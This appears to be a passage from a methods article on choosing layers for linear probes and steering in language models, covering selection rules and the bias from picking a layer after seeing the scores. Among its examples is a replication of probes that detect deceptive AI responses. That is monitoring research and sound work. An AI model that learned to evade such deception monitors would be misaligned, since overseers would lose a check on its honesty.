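If a company's monitoring software can only record activations at layer 20, the company should compare the scores in column 20. With enough labelled texts, layer 20's own direction will usually score highest. If the company can record any layer and train a new direction there, it should compare the scores on the diagonal. The row maximum is useful for choosing where to apply an existing direction that can't be retrained.

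Following one text's score through the network requires a single direction that works at many layers, so the right criterion is the row average or the row minimum. Each layer may still need its own threshold.

None of the four rules identifies a good steering layer, because a reading matrix doesn't show how later layers respond to a change. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference probe predicted best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. The direct way to choose a steering layer is to test several on a separate set of prompts. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile may narrow the search if the aim is to promote one token.

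The diagonal maximum is the layer where a concept is easiest to read, but the model may have computed the concept much earlier, since a signal stays in the residual stream by default. In the example, the diagonal peaks at layer 3, but layer 1 already separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.921. The first layer with a clear own-layer score and the size of each layer's contribution to the class difference are more informative about where the model computes the concept. To show that the model uses the concept at some layer, a researcher also has to intervene there.

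### Fixed depth

The simplest rule is to use the same relative depth in every model, such as two thirds of the way through. It needs no labels, and a researcher can choose the depth before seeing any scores. It works well when AUROC varies little across layers, as in Sadeghi and Becker's models, where the AUROC at 44% of depth was almost as high as at the best layer.

The best depth can vary a lot between models, though. For the same safety concept and prompts, the layers Tsatsos selected had a median of 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and 40 in Qwen2.5-14B, which are 55% and 85% of depth, counting from zero as he does. A rule tuned on either model would have picked a layer in the other quite far from the ones he selected.

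### The highest AUROC

Most studies that use labels choose the layer with the highest AUROC, so the choice depends on the texts used to compute it. In an unreviewed report on how harmfulness directions develop during the training of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace computed a general harmfulness direction at each layer of the finished Instruct model. Layer 15 had the highest AUROC, and they used it for all 39 checkpoints they studied. Using one layer makes the checkpoints easier to compare, but the best layer in the finished model may not be the best one early in training.

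Their results also show that AUROC can mislead when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, and the directions scored about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the scores at the early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, because much of the original signal had come from vocabulary. A researcher who selects a layer using data like this may pick the one where certain words are easiest to detect.

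### Selecting on other domains

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, chose the layer without using any labels from the domain they wanted to test. They built detectors for hallucinated answers in settings where a new domain might have only 25 labelled questions, too few to set any aside for choosing a layer. They used six question-answering datasets, treating each in turn as the new domain and the other five as sources.

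In every source domain, they used 70% of the questions to find a difference-of-means direction at each layer and the other 30% to compute its AUROC. They then chose the layer with the highest average:

$$L_{m,T} = \arg\max_{j} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}^{\text{val}}_{m,s,j}$$

Here $m$ is the model, $T$ is the new domain, $S$ is the number of source domains, and $j$ is the candidate layer. Once chosen, the layer stayed the same for every repetition and every number of labelled questions.

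This keeps the layer choice from inflating the scores in the new domain. But the formula tests each source direction on questions from its own domain, so it finds a layer where hallucinations are readable within each domain. A different layer might be better for a single direction that must work across domains. Fitting the direction on four source domains and testing it on the fifth would be a more direct way to find that layer.

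Li and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B at the layer they had chosen for detection. Hallucinations fell from 67.8% to 64.6% of answers, and accuracy rose from 27.2% to 30.0%. Without a comparison with other layers, we can't tell whether the modest effect comes from the direction or the choice of layer.

### Selecting with whole groups held out

Tsatsos's procedure does test directions on unfamiliar material. He held out one of his eight prompt groups, $g$, for the final test. Among the remaining seven, he fitted a difference-of-means direction on six, scored it on the seventh, and repeated this until each of the seven had served once as the test group. The chosen layer was

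$$L_g = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq g} \text{AUROC}_j(k)$$

where $\text{AUROC}_j(k)$ is the score on group $k$ at layer $j$ of the direction fitted without groups $g$ and $k$. He then trained the actual probe on all seven groups at layer $L_g$ and tested it on group $g$. Repeating the whole procedure for each of the eight groups gave eight chosen layers per model.

The chosen layers ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seven of the eight choices fell between layers 17 and 19. The other was layer 27, the last layer, where the software returns activations after the final normalisation.

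As a check, Tsatsos repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model, the median of the eight chosen layers. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.013 and +0.011 when he moved them to the distilled models, compared with between −0.011 and +0.010 in the original analysis. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on letting the layer vary. However, the check isn't independent of the layer selection, because the eight choices behind each median together used all eight groups.

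A set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, not used in training or selection, gives a stronger test. Moving the probes to the successor models at the same fixed layers changed their AUROC on this set by −0.015 to +0.053. Even with carefully chosen layers, the probes did worse on these prompts than on the original set, with AUROCs on the base models of 0.67 to 0.84 compared with 0.88 to 0.93.

Both studies used difference-of-means directions to select the layer and then trained their final detectors by logistic regression. This usually makes little difference, but a layer that looks poor during selection may work well for the final probe. Henry compared the two methods on 102 combinations of model and concept, using the same layer for both. Logistic regression scored higher by an average of 0.002 where difference of means scored at least 0.99, and by 0.119 in the 22 cases where difference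 of means scored below 0.95.

### The middle of a plateau

When many layers score about the same, chance largely determines which one scores highest. A more stable rule is to choose the middle layer of the plateau, meaning the longest unbroken run of layers whose scores are within a set tolerance of the best. The researcher fixes this tolerance in advance, for example at one standard error.

Gilg and colleagues' preference probes plateaued from layer 26 to 35, so this rule gives layer 30 or 31, between the best layers for the two token positions. A middle layer also has good layers on both sides, so it should still work if the curve shifts slightly on new data. The rule is only suitable for reading, because steering in the same model worked best below the plateau.

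### Geometric Evolution Maps

Another idea is to wait until the direction has stopped turning. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that the usual search for a single best layer misses how a concept forms over many layers. He measures the separation of the classes at layer $\ell$ as

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma^+_\ell + \text{tr}\,\Sigma^-_\ell\right)}}$$

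where $\delta_\ell$ is the class difference and $\text{tr}\,\Sigma^+_\ell$ and $\text{tr}\,\Sigma^-_\ell$ are the total variances of the positive and negative examples. He divides the network at the low points between the peaks of this curve and calls each part a Concept Allocation Zone. The zones cover the whole network, so a layer can belong to one even if the concept is weak there.

This score can rank layers differently from AUROC because it includes variance in every direction, even those a probe would not use. If the class difference is (2, 0) and the variance on each axis is 1, $S$ is 1.41. Raising the variance on the second axis to 100 lowers $S$ to 0.20, but the AUROC of the direction (1, 0) stays at 0.921.

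*Geometric Evolution Maps*, a preprint by Henry, revised in August 2026, builds a selection rule on these zones. He takes the concept direction from the last layer of a zone (the "settled direction") and applies it at the next layer (the "handoff layer"). The last zone always ends at the final layer, so its handoff layer is also the final layer. He tested the rule on 17 concepts in each of 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These 493 combinations had an average of 2.21 zones each.

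The evidence that directions turn within a zone is fairly strong. The mean absolute cosine between the directions at a zone's start and end is 0.285, far below the noise floor of 0.970. Henry measured that floor by comparing estimates from separate halves of the examples, but he did so only at the layers with peak separation. Estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier. The mean cosine also depends on where he draws the zone boundaries, since wider zones had lower cosines.

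Henry takes the absolute value of the cosine between layers, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged. He argues that the sign only reflects which class is labeled positive. That is true at a single layer, but he uses the same labels at every layer, so a negative cosine between two layers would be a real reversal. Such a reversal would appear in a transfer matrix as a score below 0.5.

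The direction doesn't always settle by the end of a zone. For the 598 zones that end before the final layer, the mean cosine between the settled direction and the direction at the handoff layer was 0.828, and only about half of the zones exceeded 0.85. Henry didn't compare the settled direction with the directions at later layers. A row of a transfer matrix would show how many layers later the settled direction is still useful.

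### Why depth has to be controlled

Henry tested the handoff layer by removing directions from the model's activations. With $u$ as the direction, scaled to length 1, he replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

He did this at the handoff layer of every zone in one run and at the peak-separation layer of every zone in another. He then measured how much separation between the classes remained at the final layer, treating less as better. Less remained in the handoff-layer run in 341 of 493 cases, or 69%.

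This comparison favours later layers even if the direction is the same at every layer. Suppose each of ten layers adds 1 to the gap between the classes along the same direction. Removing the direction after layer 6 leaves a gap of 4, because the four remaining layers still add to it. Removing it after layer 9 leaves a gap of 1. The handoff layer is always at least as deep as the peak, so the comparison favours it.

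The first version of the preprint tried to control for depth by comparing removal at all the handoff layers with removal at a single control layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff layer. In the latest run of that design, the handoff layers won 361 of 382 cases. The deepest handoff layer was at 96% of depth on average and the control layer at 36%, so the two sides differed in depth as well as in number of layers.

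When each handoff layer was compared with one control layer at nearly the same depth, the handoff layer did better in only 263 of 493 cases ($p$ = 0.456), which is not significantly better than chance. Leaving out four models with known measurement problems raised the share to 260 of 425, but only one of eight reasonable ways to choose the models and run the test gave a significant result. Henry concludes that the handoff layers' original advantage came largely from depth.

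The new control is also limited because it uses the closest available layer, usually a neighbour of the handoff layer, where the direction may be almost as settled. The result is therefore good evidence that the exact boundary doesn't matter, but weaker evidence that settling doesn't matter at all. In 453 of the 493 cases, at least one control layer also had to come from inside a zone, because no layer comes after the final one.

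In the revised version, Henry withdraws the claim that the depth control confirmed the handoff rule. He also withdraws the claims that two types of attention differ, that there is a threshold at 400 to 500 million parameters, and that a threshold on how fast the direction turns had determined the handoff layer. The boundaries had always come from the separation curve. Henry had predicted that the middle of a zone would be the best place to intervene, but he reports in the companion paper that the results did not support this.

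Henry also compared held-out AUROC at the handoff and peak-separation layers in six models. With difference-of-means directions, the average difference was 0.0055, and its confidence interval included zero. This result gives no reason to prefer the handoff layer for a detector. It is more relevant to that choice than the removal results, because removal tests don't measure how well a direction detects a concept.

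The exact layer may often matter little. When Henry selected handoff layers separately on two halves of the examples, the two selections agreed in only 55% of cases. Yet layers chosen on one half and tested on the other beat the peak 83.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for layers chosen and tested on the same half. This comparison covered eight models and had no depth control, so it shows only that small changes in the chosen layer barely affected the outcome.

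Before applying any rule based on angles, it's worth checking that the directions are stable, because with too few examples, estimation error alone can make a direction appear to turn between layers. In Gemma-2-2B, directions estimated from two halves of the examples had a cosine of only 0.760 at the peak layer, and they led to the same handoff layer for 3 of 16 concepts. Henry fits the expected cosine between two estimates from $n$ pairs of texts each as $1/(1 + c/n)$, with a median $c$ of about 49 for this model and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 requires $n = 19c$, or about 930 pairs for a typical concept in Gemma-2-2B and 63 in GPT-2.

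### Combining several layers

A detector can also avoid the choice by using several layers at once. The usual way is to give each layer its own direction, put the scores on a common scale, and add them with weights $a_j$:

$$s(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\frac{w_j \cdot h_j(x) - m_j}{\kappa_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $\kappa_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of layer $j$'s scores. Without this scaling, the layers with the largest activations would dominate.

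How much this helps depends on whether the layers make different errors. Suppose $k$ layers each separate the classes by $D$ standard deviations, and the within-class correlation between any two layers' scores is $\rho$. Their average then separates the classes by

$$D\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations. With three layers and $D$ = 2, a correlation of 0.9 raises the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.928, while a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.974. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and so probably most of their noise, which makes widely spaced layers a better choice if they read the concept equally well.

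Applying one direction at several layers and adding the raw scores gives more weight to the output of earlier layers. The activation at layer 20 still contains layer 10's output, so a sum over layers 10 to 20 counts layer 10's output eleven times and layer 20's output once.

The weights also need to be fitted on held-out data. When Li and colleagues combined detectors from different domains, they fitted non-negative weights that add up to 1. They used scores for the new domain's questions from detectors that had not been trained on those questions, because otherwise the detector trained on the new domain would have looked better than it was. The same procedure would work with layers in place of domains.

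Henry recommends keeping the directions from all of a concept's zones, but his removal tests don show a consistent benefit from combining them. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT2-XL, removing the directions at all the handoff layers never reduced the final separation more than removing the single most effective one. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing them all reduced it more for 13 of 16 concepts. Removing a direction early also changes the later activations, so the later directions may no longer match them. The tests can't separate this effect from redundancy among the directions.

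A small pilot tested steering on sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the deep layers, a single fixed direction had almost no effect, while a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect in the pilot. In the shallow and middle layers, the settled direction was stronger for steering at a single point. The pilot covered one concept in one model, and nobody independently checked whether the text was still coherent at the strongest setting.

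## The bias from choosing a layer after seeing the scores

Post hoc selection means choosing a layer after seeing the scores and then reporting those same scores for it. Most rules for choosing a transfer layer select the one with the highest score, and the highest of many measured scores is usually too high. Each score combines how well a direction separates the classes with an error that depends on which texts are in the test set. Choosing the highest score favours layers with a large positive error, and that error won't recur on new texts.

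### The best of many noisy scores

If a direction has nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{|P| + |N| + 1}{12\,|P|\,|N|}}$$

where $|P|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of positive and negative test texts. With 50 of each, the standard error is 0.058, so a single layer scores between 0.39 and 0.61 in about 95% of test sets.

Suppose a researcher scores $k$ layers and keeps the highest result. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, she can expect a score of

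$$0.5 + c_k \cdot \text{SE}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected largest value among $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 2.07 for 32 and 3.25 for 1,024. The best of 32 layers therefore averages 0.62, and the best of the 1,024 cells in a 32-by-32 matrix averages 0.69, even though none of the directions carries any signal.

An ordinary significance test does not correct for this bias, because it assumes that the researcher looked at only one layer. A single layer without signal scores above 0.595 only 5% of the time, but at least one of 32 such layers, if they are independent, does so 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³²). Keeping false alarms at 5% would require a cut-off of about 0.67 for the best of 32 layers and 0.73 for the best of 1,024 cells.

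The number of scores is often larger than it looks. A researcher who tries three token positions and two ways of finding a direction at each of 32 layers has 192 scores to pick from. If these were independent, the highest would be 0.66 on average.

The bias remains even when the signal is real. At a true AUROC of 0.90, the standard error with 50 texts per class is about 0.03. If ten layers all have this true value and independent errors, the highest measured AUROC among them will average about 0.95.

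### Correlated layers

Errors at different layers aren't independent, since every layer processes the same texts and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. A negative text that happens to score high at layer 15 will probably score high at layer 16 too.

One can split each layer's error into a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it doesn't affect which layer wins, and it averages zero over many test sets. Only the layers' own parts inflate the maximum. If any two layers' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected best score is

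$$0.5 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; c_k \cdot \text{SE}$$

| Scores searched | 50 texts per class, independent errors | 50 texts per class, correlation 0.9 | 500 texts per class, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

In these examples, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the inflation about as much as using ten times as many texts. Real matrices are less regular. The correlation falls as layers get further apart, and two cells in the same column can have very similar or nearly unrelated directions.

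The inflation can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve evenly spaced layers per model and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at layers chosen on other data. The average difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Deeper models didn't show consistently larger differences.

Correlation between the layers' scores reduces the average inflation from choosing the best layer, but not the error that all the layers share. With an unlucky test set, every layer can score 0.05 too high and the curve will still be smooth, so smoothness is poor evidence that a peak is real.

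### The position of the peak

Even when the signal is real, the layer with the highest score may not be the best one. Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 0.91 and ten others have 0.90. Suppose also that each estimate has a standard error of 0.03 and that the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9. The best layer then has the highest score in only about a third of test sets. Choosing one of the others lowers the true AUROC by just 0.01, which hardly matters for a detector. The mistake matters much more if the researcher then claims that the model represents the concept at the chosen layer.

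Choosing a layer after seeing the scores can also make the loss in transfer look larger than it is. If a researcher picks the layer where a model's own direction scores highest and compares that score with the score of a direction from another layer, the first score is likely to be inflated more than the second.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which neurons show no overall change in activity after a treatment. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Much of this increase can be noise, because some of those neurons were quiet only by chance at the first measurement. Layers chosen for their low scores at an early training checkpoint could seem to improve later for the same reason.

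### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because brain scans contain far more locations to choose from than a language model has layers. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) discusses using the same data to select something and then to analyse it, also called double dipping. This distorts the results unless the selection and the final statistic would be independent if there were no effect.

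"Circular analysis in systems neuroscience: the dangers of double dipping" reviewed all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies that five leading journals published in 2008. It found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Those 57 studies were not necessarily wrong, since their main claims may not have depended on the circular analysis, or the distortion may have been small.

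Kriegeskorte and colleagues give an example of how large the distortion can be. People in a scanner saw pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently in any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the judgement task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

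After they selected the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. With the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object stayed significantly above chance, at about 75%. The original analysis had therefore found one real effect and one false one, and no one could have told them apart from its scores.

Choosing a layer usually introduces less bias than choosing voxels, because a voxel search can combine many small chance effects into one classifier, while a layer search picks one of a few dozen correlated scores. A closer parallel is an EEG study, cited in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, whose authors chose their time windows after inspecting the differences between conditions. The paper notes that researchers often alternate for months between looking at their data and running tests, until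 they no longer know which came first.

### Fixing the layer in advance

The simplest remedy is to name the layer, or a rule for choosing it without the labels, before computing any scores. The researcher writes down the layer, token position, method and measure, and then reports the result at that layer, whatever it is. This makes an ordinary confidence interval valid.

The p-value of a result can depend heavily on whether the layer was fixed before seeing the scores. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups. In one experiment, Robbani replaced part of the activations for one group with those for another, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's predicted survey answers moved towards the second group's real answers. For groups defined by race and political ideology, the effect at layer 11 had $p$ = 0.002 when that layer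 was tested alone, but $p$ = 0.066 when it was tested as the best of 32 layers.

Robbani could use the first value because an earlier part of the study, using a different measure, had already singled out layer 11. He still had to correct for 12 tests at layers fixed this way, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042. This result was the only one to pass. If he had picked layer 11 from the sweep itself, only the second value would have been valid.

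A replication of work on deception probes used a fixed criterion to choose the layer, and the result was disappointing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that distinguish honest from deceptive responses in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The replication applied the same kind of probe to five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It read every model at 27.5% of depth, to match the original layer 22 of 80, and didn't search for a better layer.

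The replication also set a pass mark of 0.94 in advance for one check, which tested whether a probe for deceptive role-playing worked on held-out dialogues in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe scored 0.9365. The shortfall is about a quarter of the standard error expected with 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, so it is weak evidence about whether the method works. The replication's author still reported the miss, although single train-and-test splits had given scores from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, and choosing a favorable seed would have produced a pass.

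### Choosing on separate data

A layer fixed in advance may be a poor one. A researcher can search for a better layer without inflating the score by dividing the texts into three sets, using the first to find the directions, the second to choose a layer, and the third to compute the reported score. Texts from the same pair or template have to stay in the same set.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the first two steps. It used cross-validation within the training set, keeping pairs together, to choose the layer with the highest AUROC out of 32, taking the earliest if layers tied. It didn't use the evaluation sets to choose the layer, so the choice can't have inflated the scores on them. But the chosen layer's cross-validated AUROC is still the maximum of 32 scores, so it shouldn't serve as the final result.

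The data used to choose a layer sometimes overlaps with the data used to evaluate it. Gilg and colleagues chose their steering layer on 50 pairs of tasks and measured its effect on a set of 150, but they report that the two sets shared two pairs and that 38 of the evaluation pairs contained a task from the first set.

A researcher with too few texts for three sets can use nested cross-validation, as Tsatsos did for his safety probes. This method holds out each group of texts in turn, repeats the search for a layer on the other groups, and averages the held-out scores. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its choice of layer. If the choices vary widely, the data don't identify one best layer.

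A common shortcut computes the cross-validated scores once and then, for each test group, picks the layer that scored best on the other groups. This takes less compute, but the directions that produced those other scores were usually trained partly on the test group, so its labels can still slightly influence the choice. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend repeating the selection from scratch in every round.

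A location chosen for its high score can score much lower on held-out data. Robbani also searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, including 1,024 attention heads, for places where the distances between groups' activations match the distances between their answers in Pew opinion surveys. For groups defined by age and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey distances. When he chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

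Part of that drop may come from a change in prompt wording rather than from selection bias. For one of his two corrections, he chose the head with three prompt templates and scored it with a fourth, so that correction also tests whether the result holds when the wording changes. The results for race and religion often didn't hold.

### Permutation tests for the whole matrix

If there are no separate texts, a researcher can instead find out how high the best score would have been without any signal. She keeps the directions and activations as they are, randomly reassigns the labels of the held-out texts, recomputes the whole matrix, and writes down only its highest cell. After a thousand or more repetitions, these maxima show what the search alone produces. The corrected $p$-value is

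$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled maxima} \geq \text{observed maximum}\}}{1 + K}$$

where $K$ is the number of shuffles. If reversed scores also matter, the distance from 0.5 takes the place of the AUROC itself.

Every cell uses the same shuffled labels, so the procedure preserves the correlations between layers. This makes it less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In the 32-layer example, the cut-off for the best score is about 0.67 if the errors are independent and about 0.63 if their correlation is 0.9. Any cell above the cut-off counts as significant, not just the highest.

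Like the bootstrap, the shuffle has to keep related texts together, and with paired texts it should swap the labels within each pair. In Robbani's sweep, each type of group had 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions per pair. The best layer for race and political ideology had a corrected $p$ of 0.0005 when he treated the 240 questions as independent, but 0.066, as mentioned above, when he shuffled by pair.

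The highest score can be statistically significant and still be too high. Robbani found that when 1,024 heads were scored on noise, the 95th percentile of the best correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. His observed maximum of 0.74 was well above that range but fell to about 0.6 on held-out data. The test also doesn't show whether layer 20 is better than layer 15, since both may be far above chance. Comparing them requires an interval for the difference between their scores on the same texts.

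### Cluster tests

Transfer often shows up as a block of moderately high cells, none of which would pass the cut-off alone. A cluster-based permutation test treats the block as the unit:

1. Set a threshold for single cells before looking at the results, such as an AUROC of 0.60.
2. Find all groups of neighbouring cells above the threshold and record the size of the largest.
3. Shuffle the labels, rebuild the matrix and record the largest block again, many times over.
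4. Call an observed block significant if it is larger than 95% of the largest blocks from the shuffled data.

Neighbouring layers are correlated, so large blocks also occur by chance. The shuffles show how large those blocks tend to be.

The test supports the claim that some transfer occurs in the block. It doesn't establish that every cell in the block is above chance or that transfer stops exactly at the block's edge, where noise pushes some cells over the threshold and others under it.

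The average score inside the block is also biased, in the same way that Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed with simulated brain data. They simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D, found it with a properly corrected cluster test of A against D, and then compared A with B inside it. The comparison was falsely significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because noise that raised the response to A had helped some voxels get into the region. The average for a block of transfer cells should therefore come from new texts.

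### An interval for the peak

A researcher can bootstrap the peak layer to see how well the data determine it. She resamples the test set many times, records the highest-scoring layer each time, and takes the middle 95% of those layers as an interval for the peak. Each resample must use the same texts at every layer, because otherwise the layers' errors would look independent and the interval would be too wide.

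*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports such intervals for probes that detect invented details in references, such as authors or document identifiers. It used 10,000 resamples and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the scores to break ties. Without random tie-breaking, the software might always choose the earliest of the tied layers.

These intervals can be too narrow. A layer may win partly because of a few favourable texts, and most resamples contain some of those texts, so they favour the same layer again. When several layers are nearly tied, how often each one wins is more useful than the interval's end points. Choosing the location separately on random halves of the data is a stricter check. Robbani did this 200 times and selected the same head 87 times for groups defined by religion and party. That is far more often than chance among 1,024 heads, but less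 than half the time.

### Publishing the full matrix

Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that reporting every location and correcting for the number of tests avoids selection altogether. This is easy for a transfer matrix, which has only a few thousand cells even in a large model. Readers can then see whether the best cell is part of a broad region or an isolated spike, and they can apply their own selection rule.

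Researchers should report the number of texts in each class along with the matrix. They should also list the token positions, methods and prompt sets they tried, because a complete matrix for the best of six prompt sets is still a selected result.

### Scores from random directions

All of these remedies deal with errors from the choice of test texts. A direction can also score high for a reason unrelated to the concept, and then testing it on more or different texts only confirms the high score.

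Yen found this with a probe for conflicts between a model's knowledge and the content of a text. Yen changed a year in each of a set of biographies, then had Qwen2.5-7B split them into single claims. The instruction allowed the model to correct errors, so it sometimes restored the true year and sometimes copied the wrong one. Yen then tested whether the probes trained on contradictory passages, one per layer, could distinguish 108 claims with the restored year from 62 with the copied year.

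The AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. The 95% interval for layer 28 was 0.96 to 0.99, and a permutation test that took the maximum over 21 layers gave a $p$-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. The result at layer 28 looks secure by the standards described so far.

Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions. At layer 28, the middle 95% of their AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. If the two groups of claims had not differed in any way, the standard error formula would give a range of only 0.41 to 0.59.

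The formula for one cell explains how the range can be so wide. Let $S$ be the distance between the class means divided by the square root of the total within-class variance, the same measure that Henry uses to find his zones. If no small set of coordinates dominates the variance, a random direction separates the classes by an amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $S$. The middle 95% of AUROCs then runs from

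$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96\,S}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \quad\text{to}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,S}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $S$ = 0.1 this gives 0.44 to 0.56, and with $S$ = 0.97 it gives Yen's range of 0.09 to 0.91. Random directions can thus score very high or very low whenever the two groups of texts are far apart in activation space, whatever the reason. Yen's groups were far apart, since probes trained directly on the claims had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. Yen suggests that a few high-variance directions may be responsible, but did not test this.

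Resampling the texts can't reveal the problem, because the direction stays the same. A random direction that separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9 will score about 0.9 on almost any new sample from those groups. Yen's scores varied little when the model wrote the claims again, but this shows only that the measurements were precise, because an arbitrary direction's score would have been just as stable.

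Shuffling the test labels doesn't help either, because it tests whether the scores are unrelated to the labels, and many random directions also produce scores that are related to them. The relevant comparison is with other directions on the same texts and labels.

Even that comparison depends on how one draws the random directions. Yen drew 2,000 directions in each of three ways and used the Holm correction for 21 layers, which multiplies the smallest $p$-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on.

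| How Yen drew the random directions | Corrected $p$ at layer 28 |
|---|---|
| Evenly in all directions | 0.02 |
| With the covariance of the probe's training activations | 0.01 |
| With the covariance of the claims' activations | 0.15 |

No other layer was significant under any of the three comparisons. Directions drawn with the claims' covariance are harder to beat because they lean towards the axes along which the claims vary most, which may include the axis that separates the two groups. None of the three comparisons is the single correct one, but a result that holds under two of them is some evidence for a shared signal. However, layer 28 is the entry that the software returns after the final normalisation, and Yen didn't rule out that the probe was responding to the model's next-token prediction there.

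Yen also couldn't have found layer 28 without looking at the target scores. Accuracy on the probe's own task averaged 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, and Yen's original selection rule picked layer 20. At layer 20, the probe's AUROC on the claims was 0.63, well inside the random range. Yen had decided before this test that the probe would support a general conflict signal only if it beat the random directions at half the layers or more, and it beat them at far fewer.

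For a transfer matrix, the random range depends only on the reading layer, so 32 columns need 32 ranges, not 1,024. To account for choosing the highest-scoring layer in a row, a researcher can score each random direction at every reading layer and keep its highest AUROC. With $K$ random directions, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(K+1)$, so a Holm or Bonferroni correction for 21 layers needs at least 420 directions before any result can be significant at the 5% level. Yen also trained 100 probes on shuffled labels, which was too few for the same reason.

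### When selection works against the claim

Choosing the best layer raises the transfer score, so it can't make transfer look weak. If the highest score in a row is 0.60, a researcher who cites it as evidence that the direction transfers poorly is using the score most favorable to transfer.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, apply this argument to probes that detect unanswerable questions. They trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on a kind of question left out of the training data, such as mathematics problems with a missing number. For each test, they reported the result from the layer that did best on the new questions and called it an optimistic upper bound.

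The argument applies only if the researcher picked the layer for its transfer score. Kamiński and colleagues also made a table of transfer between single datasets, using for each model the one layer where probes worked best on the datasets they were trained on. That layer can be bad for transfer. When they added two datasets, the common layer changed in three of the six models. The lowest transfer score between the mathematics sets and a set of questions about text passages fell from 0.66 to 0.38, while the highest stayed at 0.94.

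Their verdicts also changed with the selection rule. They had decided beforehand to treat the question types as separately represented if the average transfer score was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below the within-dataset score. Four of the six models met this condition at the common layer, and all six did when each probe's layer was chosen using only its own training dataset. The best-layer argument doesn't show which verdict is right, because neither rule chose layers to maximise transfer.

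They also checked for multiple comparisons, but on a different result. In conversations where the user reveals a task piece by piece, they trained probes to recognise whether the model had enough information to answer. Their weakest main score was an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 first turns, with $p \approx 2 \times 10^{-13}$. A Bonferroni correction for 49 layers requires $p$ below about 0.001, so a search over layers can't explain this score. The check shows that the probes beat chance, but not whether transfer between datasets is weak.

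Fixing the layer in advance avoids this bias. The deception-probe replication used a layer fixed at 27.5% of depth, so its AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the same dataset can't be the result of choosing a layer after seeing the scores. Its average AUROC across datasets was 0.468. This poor transfer might be specific to that layer, and only a scan over layers could show whether a probe from elsewhere in the network would have done better.

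### When a late choice does no harm

Exploration needs no correction if the researcher labels it as exploration. Looking through a matrix for interesting layers is a good way to find a hypothesis about a particular layer, which someone can then test at that layer on new texts. It becomes a problem when the researcher reports the exploratory score as the test result.

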